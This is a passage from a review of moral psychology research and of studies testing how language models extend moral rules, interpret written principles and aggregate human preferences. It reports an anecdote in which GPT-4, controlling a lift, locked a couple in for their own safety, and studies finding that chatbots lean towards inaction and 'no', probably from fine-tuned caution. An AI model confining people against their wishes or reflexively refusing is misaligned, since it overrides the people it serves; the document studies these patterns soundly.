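Critics also object that the order of the steps is arbitrary. The model puts consequences first, but it would fit the same answers equally well with norms first. Anna's scores would then change to $N = 0.48$ and $C = 0.38$, and Ben's to $N = 0.16$ and $C = 0.24$, so the two would no longer be equally sensitive to consequences, as they were under the original order. According to Gawronski and Ng, all the findings of the original study held when researchers reversed the order, so comparisons between groups seem fairly safe. For individuals, the scoring in *CAN Algorithm* may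 be better, because it takes simple differences between shares of answers and needs no order. Those scores tend to correlate with one another, though, so researchers have to control for the overlap.

The critics also objected that, to estimate the preference for inaction, $I$, the model relies on answers that go against both the norm and the consequences. Killing the student to spare other people stomach cramps is one such answer, and Anna and Ben each have a 16% chance of giving it. The critics called these answers perverse. Gawronski and Ng object to the label, since someone who dislikes acting may stay passive even when both the norm and the consequences favour action. They concede that if a person always follows either the norm or the consequences, her answers contain no reliable information about $I$.

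The most important objection for the extension of rules is that the model assumes a person's sensitivity to norms is the same in every version, and likewise their sensitivity to consequences. Suppose Clara believes that she must never kill but has no duty to rescue, and goes by consequences whenever she would not be killing anyone. She refuses to give the medicine in either version and releases the student only if the virus is mild. Her chances of acting are 0, 0, 1 and 0. The medicine cases imply that her $C$ is 0, and the release cases that it is 1, so the model cannot describe her, even though her rule is an ordinary act-based one.

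Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, in *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, tested the assumption by letting participants skip a dilemma when they were undecided, which provides enough extra data to estimate separate scores for each version. The scores differed, but in the opposite direction from Clara's, since norms that required an act had more influence than norms that forbade one. Gawronski and Ng suspect that the skip option distorted the answers, because the result contradicts most research on acts and omissions and because 74% of the skips came from dilemmas where the norm and the consequences conflicted.

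In *Norm conflicts and morality*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) defend the option because people often feel torn in those cases, which the CNI model doesn't account for. They also rewrote the dilemmas, because following the norm in some of the originals meant overruling a colleague or superior, which people might avoid for other reasons. In the new versions, an assistant had made a provisional choice that participants could freely reverse. A model with separate scores and a step for felt conflict fitted the answers much better than one that assumed constant scores. This criticism weakens the case for describing any one person with three numbers, though average differences between groups may still hold.

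### Four moral outlooks

The same study also describes individuals in another way. Its 787 participants took part in two sessions a week apart. In one session's dilemmas, a person's death was the means of saving five others, and in the other session's it was a foreseeable side effect. After each set, participants read the answers of two fictional people who had criticised each other. One consistently rejected the sacrifice and the other accepted it. Participants then said whose work should be approved, which determines who gets paid on that website.

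A statistical analysis sorted them into four groups:

- 54% sided with the person who rejected the sacrifice, whether the death was a means or a side effect.
- 22% sided with the person who accepted it both times.
- 10% rejected it when the death was a means and accepted it when the death was a side effect, a distinction philosophers call the doctrine of double effect.
- 14% had no strong leaning on sacrifice, but thought that people have a duty to make personal sacrifices for distant strangers.

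In a trolley case that let participants sacrifice themselves, this last group tended to do so. The first group preferred to do nothing, and the other two preferred to sacrifice a stranger.

Only about one person in ten distinguished between means and side effects in this test, so here too a minority may account for differences in the averages. But the groups are approximate. The researchers compared solutions with two, three and four groups and chose the best, which does not prove that people fall into four distinct types. Participants also had to choose between two given positions, and some may have agreed with neither.

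### Accepting harm and caring about everyone

Most people in the group that consistently accepted sacrifice did not think they had a duty to help distant strangers. The philosopher Guy Kahane and his colleagues had argued that accepting sacrifice and feeling such a duty are separate attitudes, and that trolley cases measure only the first. Their questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, has one part on instrumental harm, which is harming some people to benefit others, and another on impartial beneficence, which is equal concern for everyone's welfare, including strangers'. A person can score high on one part and low on the other. For example, someone who would donate a kidney to a stranger might still refuse to push anyone off a bridge.

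Six studies gave participants both the questionnaire and the CNI dilemmas. People who were more accepting of instrumental harm tended to have lower $N$ scores (average correlation −.44), but their $C$ scores were not reliably higher. Their tolerance of harm thus seems to come more from weak attachment to norms than from strong commitment to the best outcome. Impartial beneficence was not reliably linked to $C$ either, although people who scored higher on it were slightly less reluctant to act (−.14).

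Gawronski and Ng think this last correlation counts against Kahane's claim that impartial concern plays no part in such dilemmas. But it accounts for only 2% of the variation in the preference for inaction, so it is weak grounds for rejecting the claim. They also conclude that people who say they care about the greater good don't necessarily choose it. Another explanation is that the dilemmas are about whom to harm, while impartial beneficence is mostly about whom to help.

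Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer found some connection between accepting sacrifices and believing in a duty to help. Participants who consistently accepted sacrifices were more critical of people who spent money on luxuries instead of saving strangers than participants who consistently rejected sacrifices were. They were less critical than the group that believed in a duty to help.

### Learning from how choices turn out

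Experience may be part of the reason some people lean towards rules and others towards consequences. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maximilian Maier, Vanessa Cheung and Falk Lieder tested this in four experiments with 2,328 people. Participants made choices in 13 realistic dilemmas and saw what happened after each one.

One dilemma takes place on a sinking ferry in 1987. A man has frozen on a rope ladder, and the people below him will drown unless someone pushes him off. For half of the participants, the cost-benefit option always worked, so pushing him let the others escape, while leaving him there meant everyone drowned. For the other half, following the rule always worked. If they refused to push him, he slipped off on his own and the others escaped, but if they pushed him, he pulled the ladder down with him.

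In the first experiment, with 387 people, when the cost-benefit option worked, the share choosing it rose from 52% in the first dilemma to 68% in the last. When following the rule worked, that share fell from 56% to 44%. The two groups started with similar leanings but were 24 percentage points apart after 13 choices.

To find out what participants had learned, the researchers compared models in which people learned which strategy to trust with models in which they learned only whether to act. When cost-benefit reasoning worked, learning about strategies best explained the choices of 86% to 93% of participants, depending on the experiment. When rules worked, the figure was only 28% to 42%, and most of the others seem to have learned whether to act. The researchers suggest that there is a single cost-benefit strategy but many different rules, so people may learn little about other rules from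 success with one. The design may also have contributed, because following the rule meant not acting in eight of the 13 dilemmas, and participants could do fairly well by learning not to act. This makes respect for rules hard to separate from reluctance to act, even in this study.

The learning carried over to other measures. Participants for whom cost-benefit reasoning had worked later scored 0.56 standard deviations higher on the instrumental-harm part of the Oxford scale than those for whom rules had worked. In the second experiment, participants also divided £200 between two medical charities, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's decision. One charity promotes trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research, and the other supports conventional research. Participants gave the first charity an average of £97.70 if cost-benefit reasoning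 had worked for them and £86.73 if rules had.

The evidence on donations is weaker than the evidence on attitudes. The difference in the second experiment was small (0.17 standard deviations) and barely significant. In the third experiment, with 834 people, there was no reliable effect across all participants, but there was a clear one among those who seemed to have learned about strategies. The effect was also clear for that group in a fourth experiment, which measured donations about two hours later in what looked like an unrelated study.

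Focusing on those people makes sense if only lessons about strategies can carry over to a new kind of choice. But the researchers selected them by their choices during the dilemmas, so the comparison is no longer fully random. When cost-benefit reasoning worked, people who already favoured it may have looked more like successful learners, and they might have given more to the first charity anyway.

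### How fixed such styles are

Researchers have often treated scores on these scales as measures of stable traits, and some evidence supports this. When 195 Americans completed the CNI dilemmas twice, a month apart, the correlation between their two scores was .81 for $C$ and .84 for $N$, but only .41 for $I$, partly because the answers used to calculate $I$ were inconsistent even within a single session.

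These correlations show that people kept their places relative to one another, but they would be just as high if everyone's $N$ had risen by the same amount, so they don't rule out change in the scores. A person's score may also stay the same because her experiences do. A nurse who often sees shortcuts go wrong may rely on rules for decades and seem to have a fixed character, but the learning experiments suggest that she might change if she moved to a ward where the shortcuts worked.

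Small changes in circumstances also affect the scores. Participants became less sensitive to norms while listening to happy music and more sensitive when they played the role of a supervisor. They became less sensitive to consequences when a dilemma used "might" instead of "will" to describe an outcome. People asked what they would do were less sensitive to norms, and more reluctant to act, than people asked what was acceptable.

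The longest delay between the learning task and the later measures was about nine hours, so the experiments don't show that a few hours of experience can permanently change how someone reasons. Every group also saw outcomes, so the gap of 0.56 standard deviations is the difference between the effects of two opposite lessons. The effect of either lesson alone was probably smaller.

Maier and his colleagues estimate that at most 5% of people would follow rules regardless of the consequences, because at least 95% showed some form of learning. This limit is probably too low. Some of the 95% had learned only whether to act. Also, someone who experiments in a game about a ferry may still refuse to break a promise in real life.

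The researchers suggest that people could resolve some moral disagreements by sharing their experiences. This could help two people who disagree because one has seen rules succeed and the other has seen them fail. It would not help if they disagreed about which outcomes are good, or if one of them thought the rule must be followed whatever happens.

Learning from outcomes could also help explain differences between communities. Someone who grew up amid revenge killings like those the Yali feared might learn to distrust cost-benefit reasoning even where nobody would take revenge. To test this, researchers could give the 13 dilemmas to people from places where breaking rules has turned out well and from places where it has turned out badly, then compare their first choices, which they make before learning anything from the experiment.

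## Tests of how language models extend rules

Language models learn from text by people who extend moral rules in different ways, so a model's pattern could resemble one group's, an average of many, or nobody's. Researchers can test this by giving models the same cases they give people. Models change quickly, so each result holds only for the models tested. Most of the results below date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest came out by early July 2026.

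### New stories for familiar rules

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) reports five experiments with 13 models on cases where a rule's wording and its purpose conflict. These are the closest match to the human experiments. Earlier tests had used stories that were already online when the models were trained, so a model might have memorised the answers.

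Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote new stories to match the old ones. In the original stories about a restaurant that bans dogs, a guide dog violates only the rule's wording and a naughty monkey violates only its purpose. The new versions use a service dog and a squawking parrot instead. The researchers did the same for rules about parks, shoes and hunting. Four models and 115 people had rated the stories on a seven-point scale by January 2025. None of the models had training data later than May 2024.

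Wording and purpose both affected every model's verdicts on the new stories. People gave the wording slightly less weight in the new stories than in the old ones, although the researchers had expected the same results from both. Breaking a rule's wording raised people's ratings by 2.78 points in the new stories, compared with 3.08 in the old. All four models shifted in the same direction, which memorised answers can't easily explain because nobody had published answers to the new stories. But the shift among people was tiny, accounting for less than 0.1% of the variation in their ratings, and was only just significant (p = .036), so the agreement between people and models on this point may be partly luck.

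A second experiment used four newer and cheaper models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers also varied the instructions and reversed the rating scale. The median correlation between the models' average ratings and people's was 0.91, and the lowest was 0.78.

Half of the stories are clear cases that almost any reader would get right, so this result may sound closer to perfect agreement than it is. Suppose people give the ratings in the middle column below, and a model reverses the weights they give to wording and purpose.

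| What the act does | People | Model with reversed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the wording and defeats the purpose | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Breaks only the wording | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Defeats only the purpose | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Neither | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both columns average 4, so the correlation is

$$r = \frac{(2.5)(2.5) + (0.5)(-0.5) + (-0.5)(0.5) + (-2.5)(-2.5)}{2(2.5^2) + 2(0.5^2)} = \frac{12}{13} \approx 0.92.$$

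A model could therefore match people this well while disagreeing with them about every hard case. The sizes of the effects of wording and purpose are better evidence. Across instructions and scales, the effect of wording on the models' ratings ranged from 1.75 to 2.72, and the effect of purpose from 0.80 to 1.19. The models gave more weight to wording than to purpose, as people have in most of the human experiments.

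The models' answers varied less than people's. In the first experiment, Nunes and colleagues adjusted each model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to match the spread of human answers as closely as possible. The average standard deviation was still between 0.57 and 0.70 for the models, compared with 1.16 for people. The difference was not statistically reliable for two of the four models. Some models gave certain stories the same rating every time.

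It also matters which people the models resemble. The 115 participants came from Prolific, an online recruitment site. Their average age was 36, and 79 were women. In Hannikainen's survey of 15 countries, the extra weight people gave to the wording varied markedly by country, so a model that closely matches one online sample must match some of those countries less well.

### Hurried answers and longer reasoning

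In two further experiments, Nunes and colleagues tested whether mentioning Flanagan and colleagues' four-second limit in a prompt would make models rely less on the wording, as the real limit had done with people. Each model replied with a single number, so it did the same amount of computation whether it was told to answer within four seconds or to reflect for fifteen.

Mentioning a time limit in the prompt did not change the answers of GPT-4o or Llama 3.2. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 54% of cases that broke only a rule's wording as violations when the prompt mentioned a four-second limit, and 70% when it asked for reflection, close to the human figures of 52% and 67%. But its answers to cases that broke only the rule's purpose barely changed, whereas people's did. Among the newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted much as people do, giving the wording more weight when the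 prompt asked for reflection. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave the purpose more weight instead. All these effects often disappeared when the researchers changed the instructions or renumbered the answers.

A model that imitates people in a hurry may predict their answers well, but a time limit in the prompt is no reason to apply a rule differently. Nunes and colleagues therefore regard ignoring the time limit as a sign of competence. On this view, a closer match with human answers is not always an improvement.

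Their last experiment varied how much the models reasoned before answering, instead of just mentioning reasoning. It tested five models released by early July 2026 at low, medium and high effort. Effort made no detectable difference for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini or Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5 shifted towards the rule's purpose with more effort. Breaking the wording made it 79 percentage points more likely to see a violation at low effort and 69 points more likely at high effort. The open model GPT-OSS also shifted towards the purpose, and it saw fewer violations overall at medium and high effort. The researchers think people given more time shifted towards the wording because the delay let them suppress a quick moral reaction. Models may have no such reaction, in which case there was no reason to expect extra reasoning to affect them the same way.

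### How models judge compliance with written principles

The principles that developers write for AI systems are often very broad, unlike the concrete rules on restaurant signs. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* describes an exchange in which GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or, through inaction, to let them come to harm, so it is not act-based. Earlier in the exchange, a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. It later released them on the grounds that keeping them there risked doing more harm than good.

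The main experiment tested how consistently models interpret 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. Five open models from 2024 and 2025 judged whether chatbot responses in real conversations complied with each principle. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. That share was over 85% for two principles, which called for recognising universal equality and for desiring only humanity's benefit.

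These figures make the judges look more divided than they were, because a single dissent is enough to break unanimity. If each judge independently gives the less popular verdict with probability $d$, all five agree with probability

$$(1-d)^5 + d^5.$$

The models would fail to agree in half of the conversations if $d$ were only 0.13, and in 85% of them if $d$ were 0.32. Even so, a developer would get noticeably different verdicts depending on which of these models they used. In constitutional AI, these verdicts become training data, so the judge's reading of a principle can shape how the next model behaves.

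To find out how the judges read principles by default, the researchers asked for each verdict three times: with no guidance, with an instruction to read the principle narrowly and with an instruction to read it broadly. Where the narrow and broad readings led to opposite verdicts, they checked which one the unguided verdict matched. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average. The models read a principle about existential risks to humanity broadly in almost every case, but most of them leaned towards a narrow reading of a principle about being ethical and avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism.

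In this paper, a narrow reading stays close to the text and a broad one follows the rule's purpose. These models therefore seem to favour purpose, while the models in the restaurant experiments favoured wording. The kind of rule may explain the difference. "No dogs" has a clear literal meaning that a reader can fall back on, but a principle about humanity's benefit hardly has one. If so, a model's behaviour with signs and statutes is a poor guide to how it will extend a broad moral principle.

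The researchers then tried two ways of reducing disagreement. For the five most contested principles, they told all the judges to use the same method of interpretation, trying 12 methods based on those used by courts. Judges given no method disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five. Many of the methods reduced disagreement about a principle against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the one about benefiting humanity.

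The other approach was to rewrite the principle. A single model judged each conversation using all 12 methods, and the researchers measured disagreement by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_y p_y \log_2 p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the share of the methods that lead to verdict $y$. Entropy is 0 when all 12 agree, 0.41 when one dissents and 1 when they split evenly. Rewriting the principle that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty, so that they must not promote or condone it, cut the average entropy from 0.27 to 0.03.

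A soup recipe does nothing to discourage torture, so a strict judge could say that it violates the original principle, but it satisfies the new one under any method because it doesn't promote torture. The rewrite removed the disagreement by replacing a duty to oppose torture with a rule against promoting it. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the new version would allow a model to stay neutral when a user defends torture. The judges agreed more because the new principle required less, and the paper acknowledges that greater consistency doesn't guarantee a reading that the rule's author would accept.

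### Minority answers and coin flips

People who want to allocate donated kidneys fairly may still disagree about who should get one. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared human choices from earlier studies with those of models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In one experiment, two patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and only one could have the kidney. Over 14 such pairs, 17.3% of human answers were minority choices. Each model answered the same questions 60 times, and 0.2% to 6.2% of its answers were minority choices, depending on the model.

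One person asked the same question 60 times might also answer consistently, so 60 answers from one model are not comparable to answers from 60 people. But a single model may advise a great many people. If 17% of people chose the less popular patient in each case, two people picked at random would agree $0.83^2 + 0.17^2 = 72\%$ of the time. If a model chose that patient 3% of the time, two of its users would get the same advice 94% of the time, and neither would have any sign that the case was controversial.

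The models also weighed the patients' features differently from people. When one patient was better on every count, they agreed with the near-unanimous human choice, but in cases that divided people, most models often preferred the patient the majority rejected. The models gave more weight to expected years of life gained, while people cared more about how long a patient had been waiting. Some models chose by a single feature. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while people sometimes chose an older one if the younger drank heavily and had a history of cancer.

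People often admitted that they could not decide. When respondents could flip a coin, people did so across most of the pairs of patients, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped more often than the other models, but still much less than people. Rewording the option, for example as "Both patients deserve the kidney", made little difference to most models. The human data come mainly from WEIRD populations, so the comparison shows only that the models are more decisive than those people.

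### A preference for inaction or for saying no

Models also seem to favour inaction more than people do. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models recommended inaction more often than people did. Unlike people, most of the models were also biased towards the word "no", so their advice could flip when a question was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models still showed both biases when the dilemmas were more natural, but people showed neither.

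In October 2026, Lee, Song and colleagues built a larger test, described in *OMIT the Action*, with 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a friend can put a badly injured deer out of its misery. In the first version, you decide whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and you decide whether to intervene. Someone who chooses not to act both times lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second. Lee and colleagues call this omission bias.

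| Model | "No" to both versions |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 55% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 30% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 49% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 11% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 27% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 17% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% |

Larger models in the same family had less of this bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least, but it answered "yes" to both versions 23% of the time, so it often erred in the opposite direction. The dilemmas were unusually hard because Lee and colleagues had a model answer each one from five philosophical perspectives and kept only those on which the perspectives disagreed. The rate of omission bias averaged 30% on these dilemmas and about 12% on the discarded ones.

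The test can't separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no", because inaction is the "no" answer in both versions. Since Cheung and colleagues found both biases, some of the percentages in the table may reflect only the preference for "no".

Answering "no" twice can also be principled. A person with an act-based rule against killing animals would refuse to order the deer's death, but might not think she had a duty to stop someone else from killing it. She is extending her rule consistently, but the test counts her answers as biased, which assumes that only the outcome for the deer matters. The bias towards "no" is harder to defend, since no moral rule depends on how someone phrases a question.

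Other superficial changes can alter a model's answers too. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences could not be upheld. Results based on a single wording therefore deserve little weight. The restaurant experiments are more convincing in this respect, because the effects of wording and purpose persisted when the instructions were changed in several ways and the scale was reversed.

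### The same dilemma in nine languages

A model trained on text in many languages might extend a rule differently depending on the language of the question. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) tested this with six models and nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. The hypothesis was that people who live with corrupt or unreliable institutions may write more leniently about bribery or tax evasion, and that models may learn this leniency from their writing. For example, where officials steal the taxes, people may think the rule against evading tax has lost its purpose.

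In the first study, whose questions named the institutional problem outright, Powdthavee found no sign of such an effect in 48,128 ratings. The second study added ambiguous versions, which described the same situations without naming the problem, and compared both versions with personal dilemmas, such as whether to deceive a friend. Answers to the ambiguous questions differed more between languages than answers to the personal dilemmas did (p = .007), but answers to the explicit questions did not reliably do so (p = .142). Powdthavee suggests that naming corruption triggers the same trained response in every language, while a vaguer description lets differences between languages show.

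The evidence for this explanation is weak. The test Powdthavee specified in advance compared the ambiguous questions directly with the explicit ones, and the difference was not significant (p = .086). The ambiguous questions also came only in a direct translation, while the others came in a freer one as well. If the averages pooled both versions, quirks of translation would have partly cancelled out for the other questions but not for the ambiguous ones, where they could have been mistaken for moral differences.

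The differences between languages did not clearly follow the quality of institutions. Across all nine languages, the correlation between the difference in two languages' answers and the difference in their countries' institutions was only 0.16, which was not significant. It rose to 0.52 without Chinese, but Powdthavee decided to exclude Chinese after seeing the results. Hindi answers were the most lenient about institutional wrongs, although India does not have the worst institutions in the sample. The differences were also small, with a standard deviation between languages of 0.34 on a five-point scale for the most divisive of the ambiguous questions.

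The study included no verdicts from Danish or Bengali speakers. It therefore can't show whether a model that answers more leniently in Bengali resembles Bengali speakers, or whether one that gives the same answer in every language misses a real disagreement among people.

Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, asked models what people in various countries believe and compared the answers with the World Values Survey, in which people in 55 countries rated how justifiable acts such as cheating on taxes are. On a scale from −1 to 1, the variance between countries was 0.075 in the survey but only 0.004 to 0.021 in the models' answers, which means the models' standard deviations were about a quarter to a half of the real ones. But the models were tiny and outdated, with fewer than a billion parameters each. They also rated the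 acts as justifiable on average, while people mostly condemned them, so they represented moral views poorly overall.

A companion study by much the same team, *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025), included larger models. GPT-4o's answers correlated with the surveys much better than those of most earlier models. Size alone did not ensure a high correlation, since one Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a correlation near zero and an older one had a negative correlation.

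Newer models may still flatten cultural differences despite these correlations. The correlations cover every combination of country and topic, and people nearly everywhere condemn some acts more than others. A model that reproduced this shared pattern could have a high correlation even if it gave the same answers for every country. Powdthavee also points out that describing what people in a country think is different from reasoning as one of them would. A model may correctly report that two countries disagree about an act and still judge it the same way for users in both.

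### Training that carries over to new cases

Developers can change these patterns by training a model on examples, but they can't include every case the model will meet. Its behavior in other cases depends on how it extends the examples.

Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 30 kidney decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten others from the same people. Training raised the best model's accuracy in predicting individual choices from 58% to 77%, or from 45% to 66% when people could also flip a coin. The models learned to flip coins too, but mostly in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. A simple decision tree trained only on these examples predicted the choices about as well.

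Those test cases closely resembled the training cases. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether training also carries over to different kinds of cases. They started with a version of Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, that would help with almost anything and gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They wrote four constitutions. Three drew on the ethical theories of deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics, which focuses on good character. The fourth required the model to serve humans and defer to them.

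A larger model used each constitution to revise answers to harmful requests, and the researchers trained Mistral on 500 of the revised answers along with 500 ordinary helpful ones. They trained some versions on many kinds of harmful request. They trained others only on requests involving harassment, or only on requests involving illegal acts, and removed any that overlapped with a category they planned to test.

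The narrow training made the models safer on a test that covered many kinds of harm. Even the least successful version gave unsafe answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. The virtue-ethics constitution produced the safest model overall after broad training, but the consequentialist constitution did so after training on harassment alone. A developer who compared constitutions only on familiar kinds of cases might therefore pick one that works less well on new ones.

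A model could become safer just by learning to refuse anything that looks bad, which all four constitutions would support. To check for this, Del Pinal and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements typical of different moral outlooks. The consequentialist models, including those with narrow training, agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones, and the deontological models did the reverse. The results were less clear for the models that were supposed to defer to humans, partly because the one with broad training hedged so much. The test was weak for the virtue-ethics models, because the original model already agreed with most virtue-ethics statements.

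This resembles what Ayars and Nichols found in people. After learning a few consequence-based rules, they expected the next rule to be consequence-based too. Both people and models seem to generalise from a few examples. But Ayars and Nichols tested how people applied a new rule, whereas Del Pinal and colleagues asked models which statements they agreed with. Nunes and colleagues cite research in which models' verdicts on concrete cases were sometimes unrelated to the abstract views they expressed. A model whose answers indicate that it always follows moral rules may not follow them in a case like the footbridge, where its constitution and a consequentialist one would probably lead to opposite verdicts. The experiment also used only one small model, so larger models may generalise differently.

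Training can also affect how models respond to new cases in ways that nobody intended. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this fine-tuning probably caused the biases towards inaction and towards "no". Developers presumably wanted their chatbots to be cautious about harmful requests. If that caution caused the biases, the models extended it to dilemmas in which doing nothing is also harmful.

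## Should an AI follow the majority, the user or the local culture?

Training shapes how a model extends rules, so developers have to choose a pattern to aim for. Under many proposals, the model would match people's judgments as they are. But people differ, so each proposal also has to specify whose judgments count and how to combine them.

### Three ways to match the same people

Suppose a hospital tells its AI assistant not to share a patient's medical information outside her care team unless she consents. The rule exists to spare patients harm and embarrassment. A patient is unconscious after an accident when her estranged brother phones. He is about to have an operation, has heard that she is allergic to an anaesthetic, and wants to know which one in case he has the same allergy. A hundred people rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to tell him.

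| What they go by | People | Verdict | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 45 | Forbidden, because she hasn't consented | 1 |
| Purpose | 30 | Allowed, because it won't harm or embarrass her | 5 |
| Consequences | 25 | Allowed, because it could save his life | 5 |

An assistant could "match people" in several ways, and they give different answers here. The majority would tell the brother, by 55% to 45%, and the median rating of 5 also favours telling him. But the most common pattern is to follow the wording, and an assistant that copied it would refuse. An assistant that went by the mean rating would also refuse, because the mean is $0.45 \times 1 + 0.55 \times 5 = 3.2$, which is below the midpoint.

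Matching people's verdicts is also different from matching their patterns. Suppose the brother makes two more requests.

| What he asks | Wording (45) | Purpose (30) | Consequences (25) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which anaesthetic she is allergic to | forbid | allow | allow | allow |
| Whether she has been treated for addiction, because their frail mother depends on her | forbid | forbid | allow | forbid |
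| Who has visited her, so that he can pester them | allow | forbid | forbid | forbid |

The people who go by purpose agree with the majority all three times, although they are only 30% of the group. A model trained on these majority verdicts could easily learn to go by purpose. If purpose conflicted with both the wording and the consequences in a fourth request, the model's verdict would match only 30% of the group.

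Researchers often score models only on their verdicts. For *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) had 101 people judge 300 scenarios and counted a model's prediction as aligned if it matched the most common verdict. Their system's predictions were aligned about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for language models that simply answered a prompt. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. Of the people who judged it, 59% supported him, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him. A model that predicted "support" would count as aligned, even though two in five people gave a different verdict, and the score doesn't take anyone's reasons into account.

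*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on making language models behave in socially desirable ways. It found that the papers were often vague about which people a model is meant to match and rarely gave a theoretical justification for their choices.

### Letting people vote

An early proposal was to let people vote. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18 million of the Moral Machine choices about self-driving cars, made by 1.3 million visitors, to estimate how much weight each visitor gave to features such as the number and age of the victims. Because a car with failed brakes can't consult a million separate models, they averaged the weights to create a single model voter, whose preference decides each new case. When they compared this method with a simulated vote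 among the individual models, the results matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

The average voter can still overrule a majority if the minority feels more strongly. In the hospital, 45 people are three points below the midpoint and 55 are one point above it, so the average voter would refuse. The average voter can also hold a view that nobody holds. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) describes two voters who both want fewer deaths, but one would rather sacrifice pedestrians and the other passengers. If they felt equally strongly, the average voter would be indifferent between the two groups.

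The case for voting is that machines will face these choices before philosophers agree on the answers. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that society's combined judgment is the best available substitute for agreed principles. One objection is that the voters may know little and not care much. Each visitor to the website made only about 14 choices, perhaps without much thought. The researchers reply that much of the resulting error cancels out across many voters, and that developers can also choose better-informed ones. Some of the researchers helped a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food, where a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff voted on who should get it. Many made up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time.

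A hospital could likewise poll its patients, their relatives and its nurses. But the result would depend heavily on the proportion of each group in the poll, because relatives might want disclosure more than patients do.

Even well-informed voters can outvote the same minority every time. If the hospital always follows the majority, the 45 people who go by the wording will lose every case like the brother's. Noothigattu and colleagues reduce this risk by holding a vote only when the law doesn't settle the matter. That protects minorities where they have legal rights, but someone still has to decide which rights a vote should not be able to override.

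### The voting rule inside ordinary training

Developers who train a language model on human feedback use something like a voting rule. Usually, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called a reward model, learns from these comparisons to score responses. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, under ideal conditions, the scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method that ranks each response by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. If developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice, as many do, the scores instead follow the Copeland rule, which counts how many alternatives a response beats by majority vote.

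The two rules can lead to different choices when the assistant has a third option, such as passing the brother's question on to the patient's doctor. Suppose the 45 people who go by the rule's wording like this option best, since it doesn't break the rule, then refusing, then telling. Everyone else prefers telling, then passing the question on, then refusing.

| Response | Preferred to telling | Preferred to passing it on | Preferred to refusing | Average (Borda) | Majority wins (Copeland) |
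|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell him | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 2 |
| Pass it on | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 1 |
| Refuse | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | 0 |

The Borda count favours passing the question on, a compromise that nobody ranks last, while the Copeland rule favours telling him. Critics of the Borda count say it rewards bland answers.

It is also sensitive to near-copies. If the comparisons included nine paraphrases of "pass it on", and people were indifferent between them, each would average 54.5% and telling him would win with 55%, although nobody had changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others.

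Comparisons also don't measure how strongly people feel. If the 45 people had rated telling the brother 3 instead of 1, the mean would have been 4.1, just above the midpoint, but a comparison between telling and refusing would still have come out 55 to 45. Under certain assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one is enough to recover the missing information.

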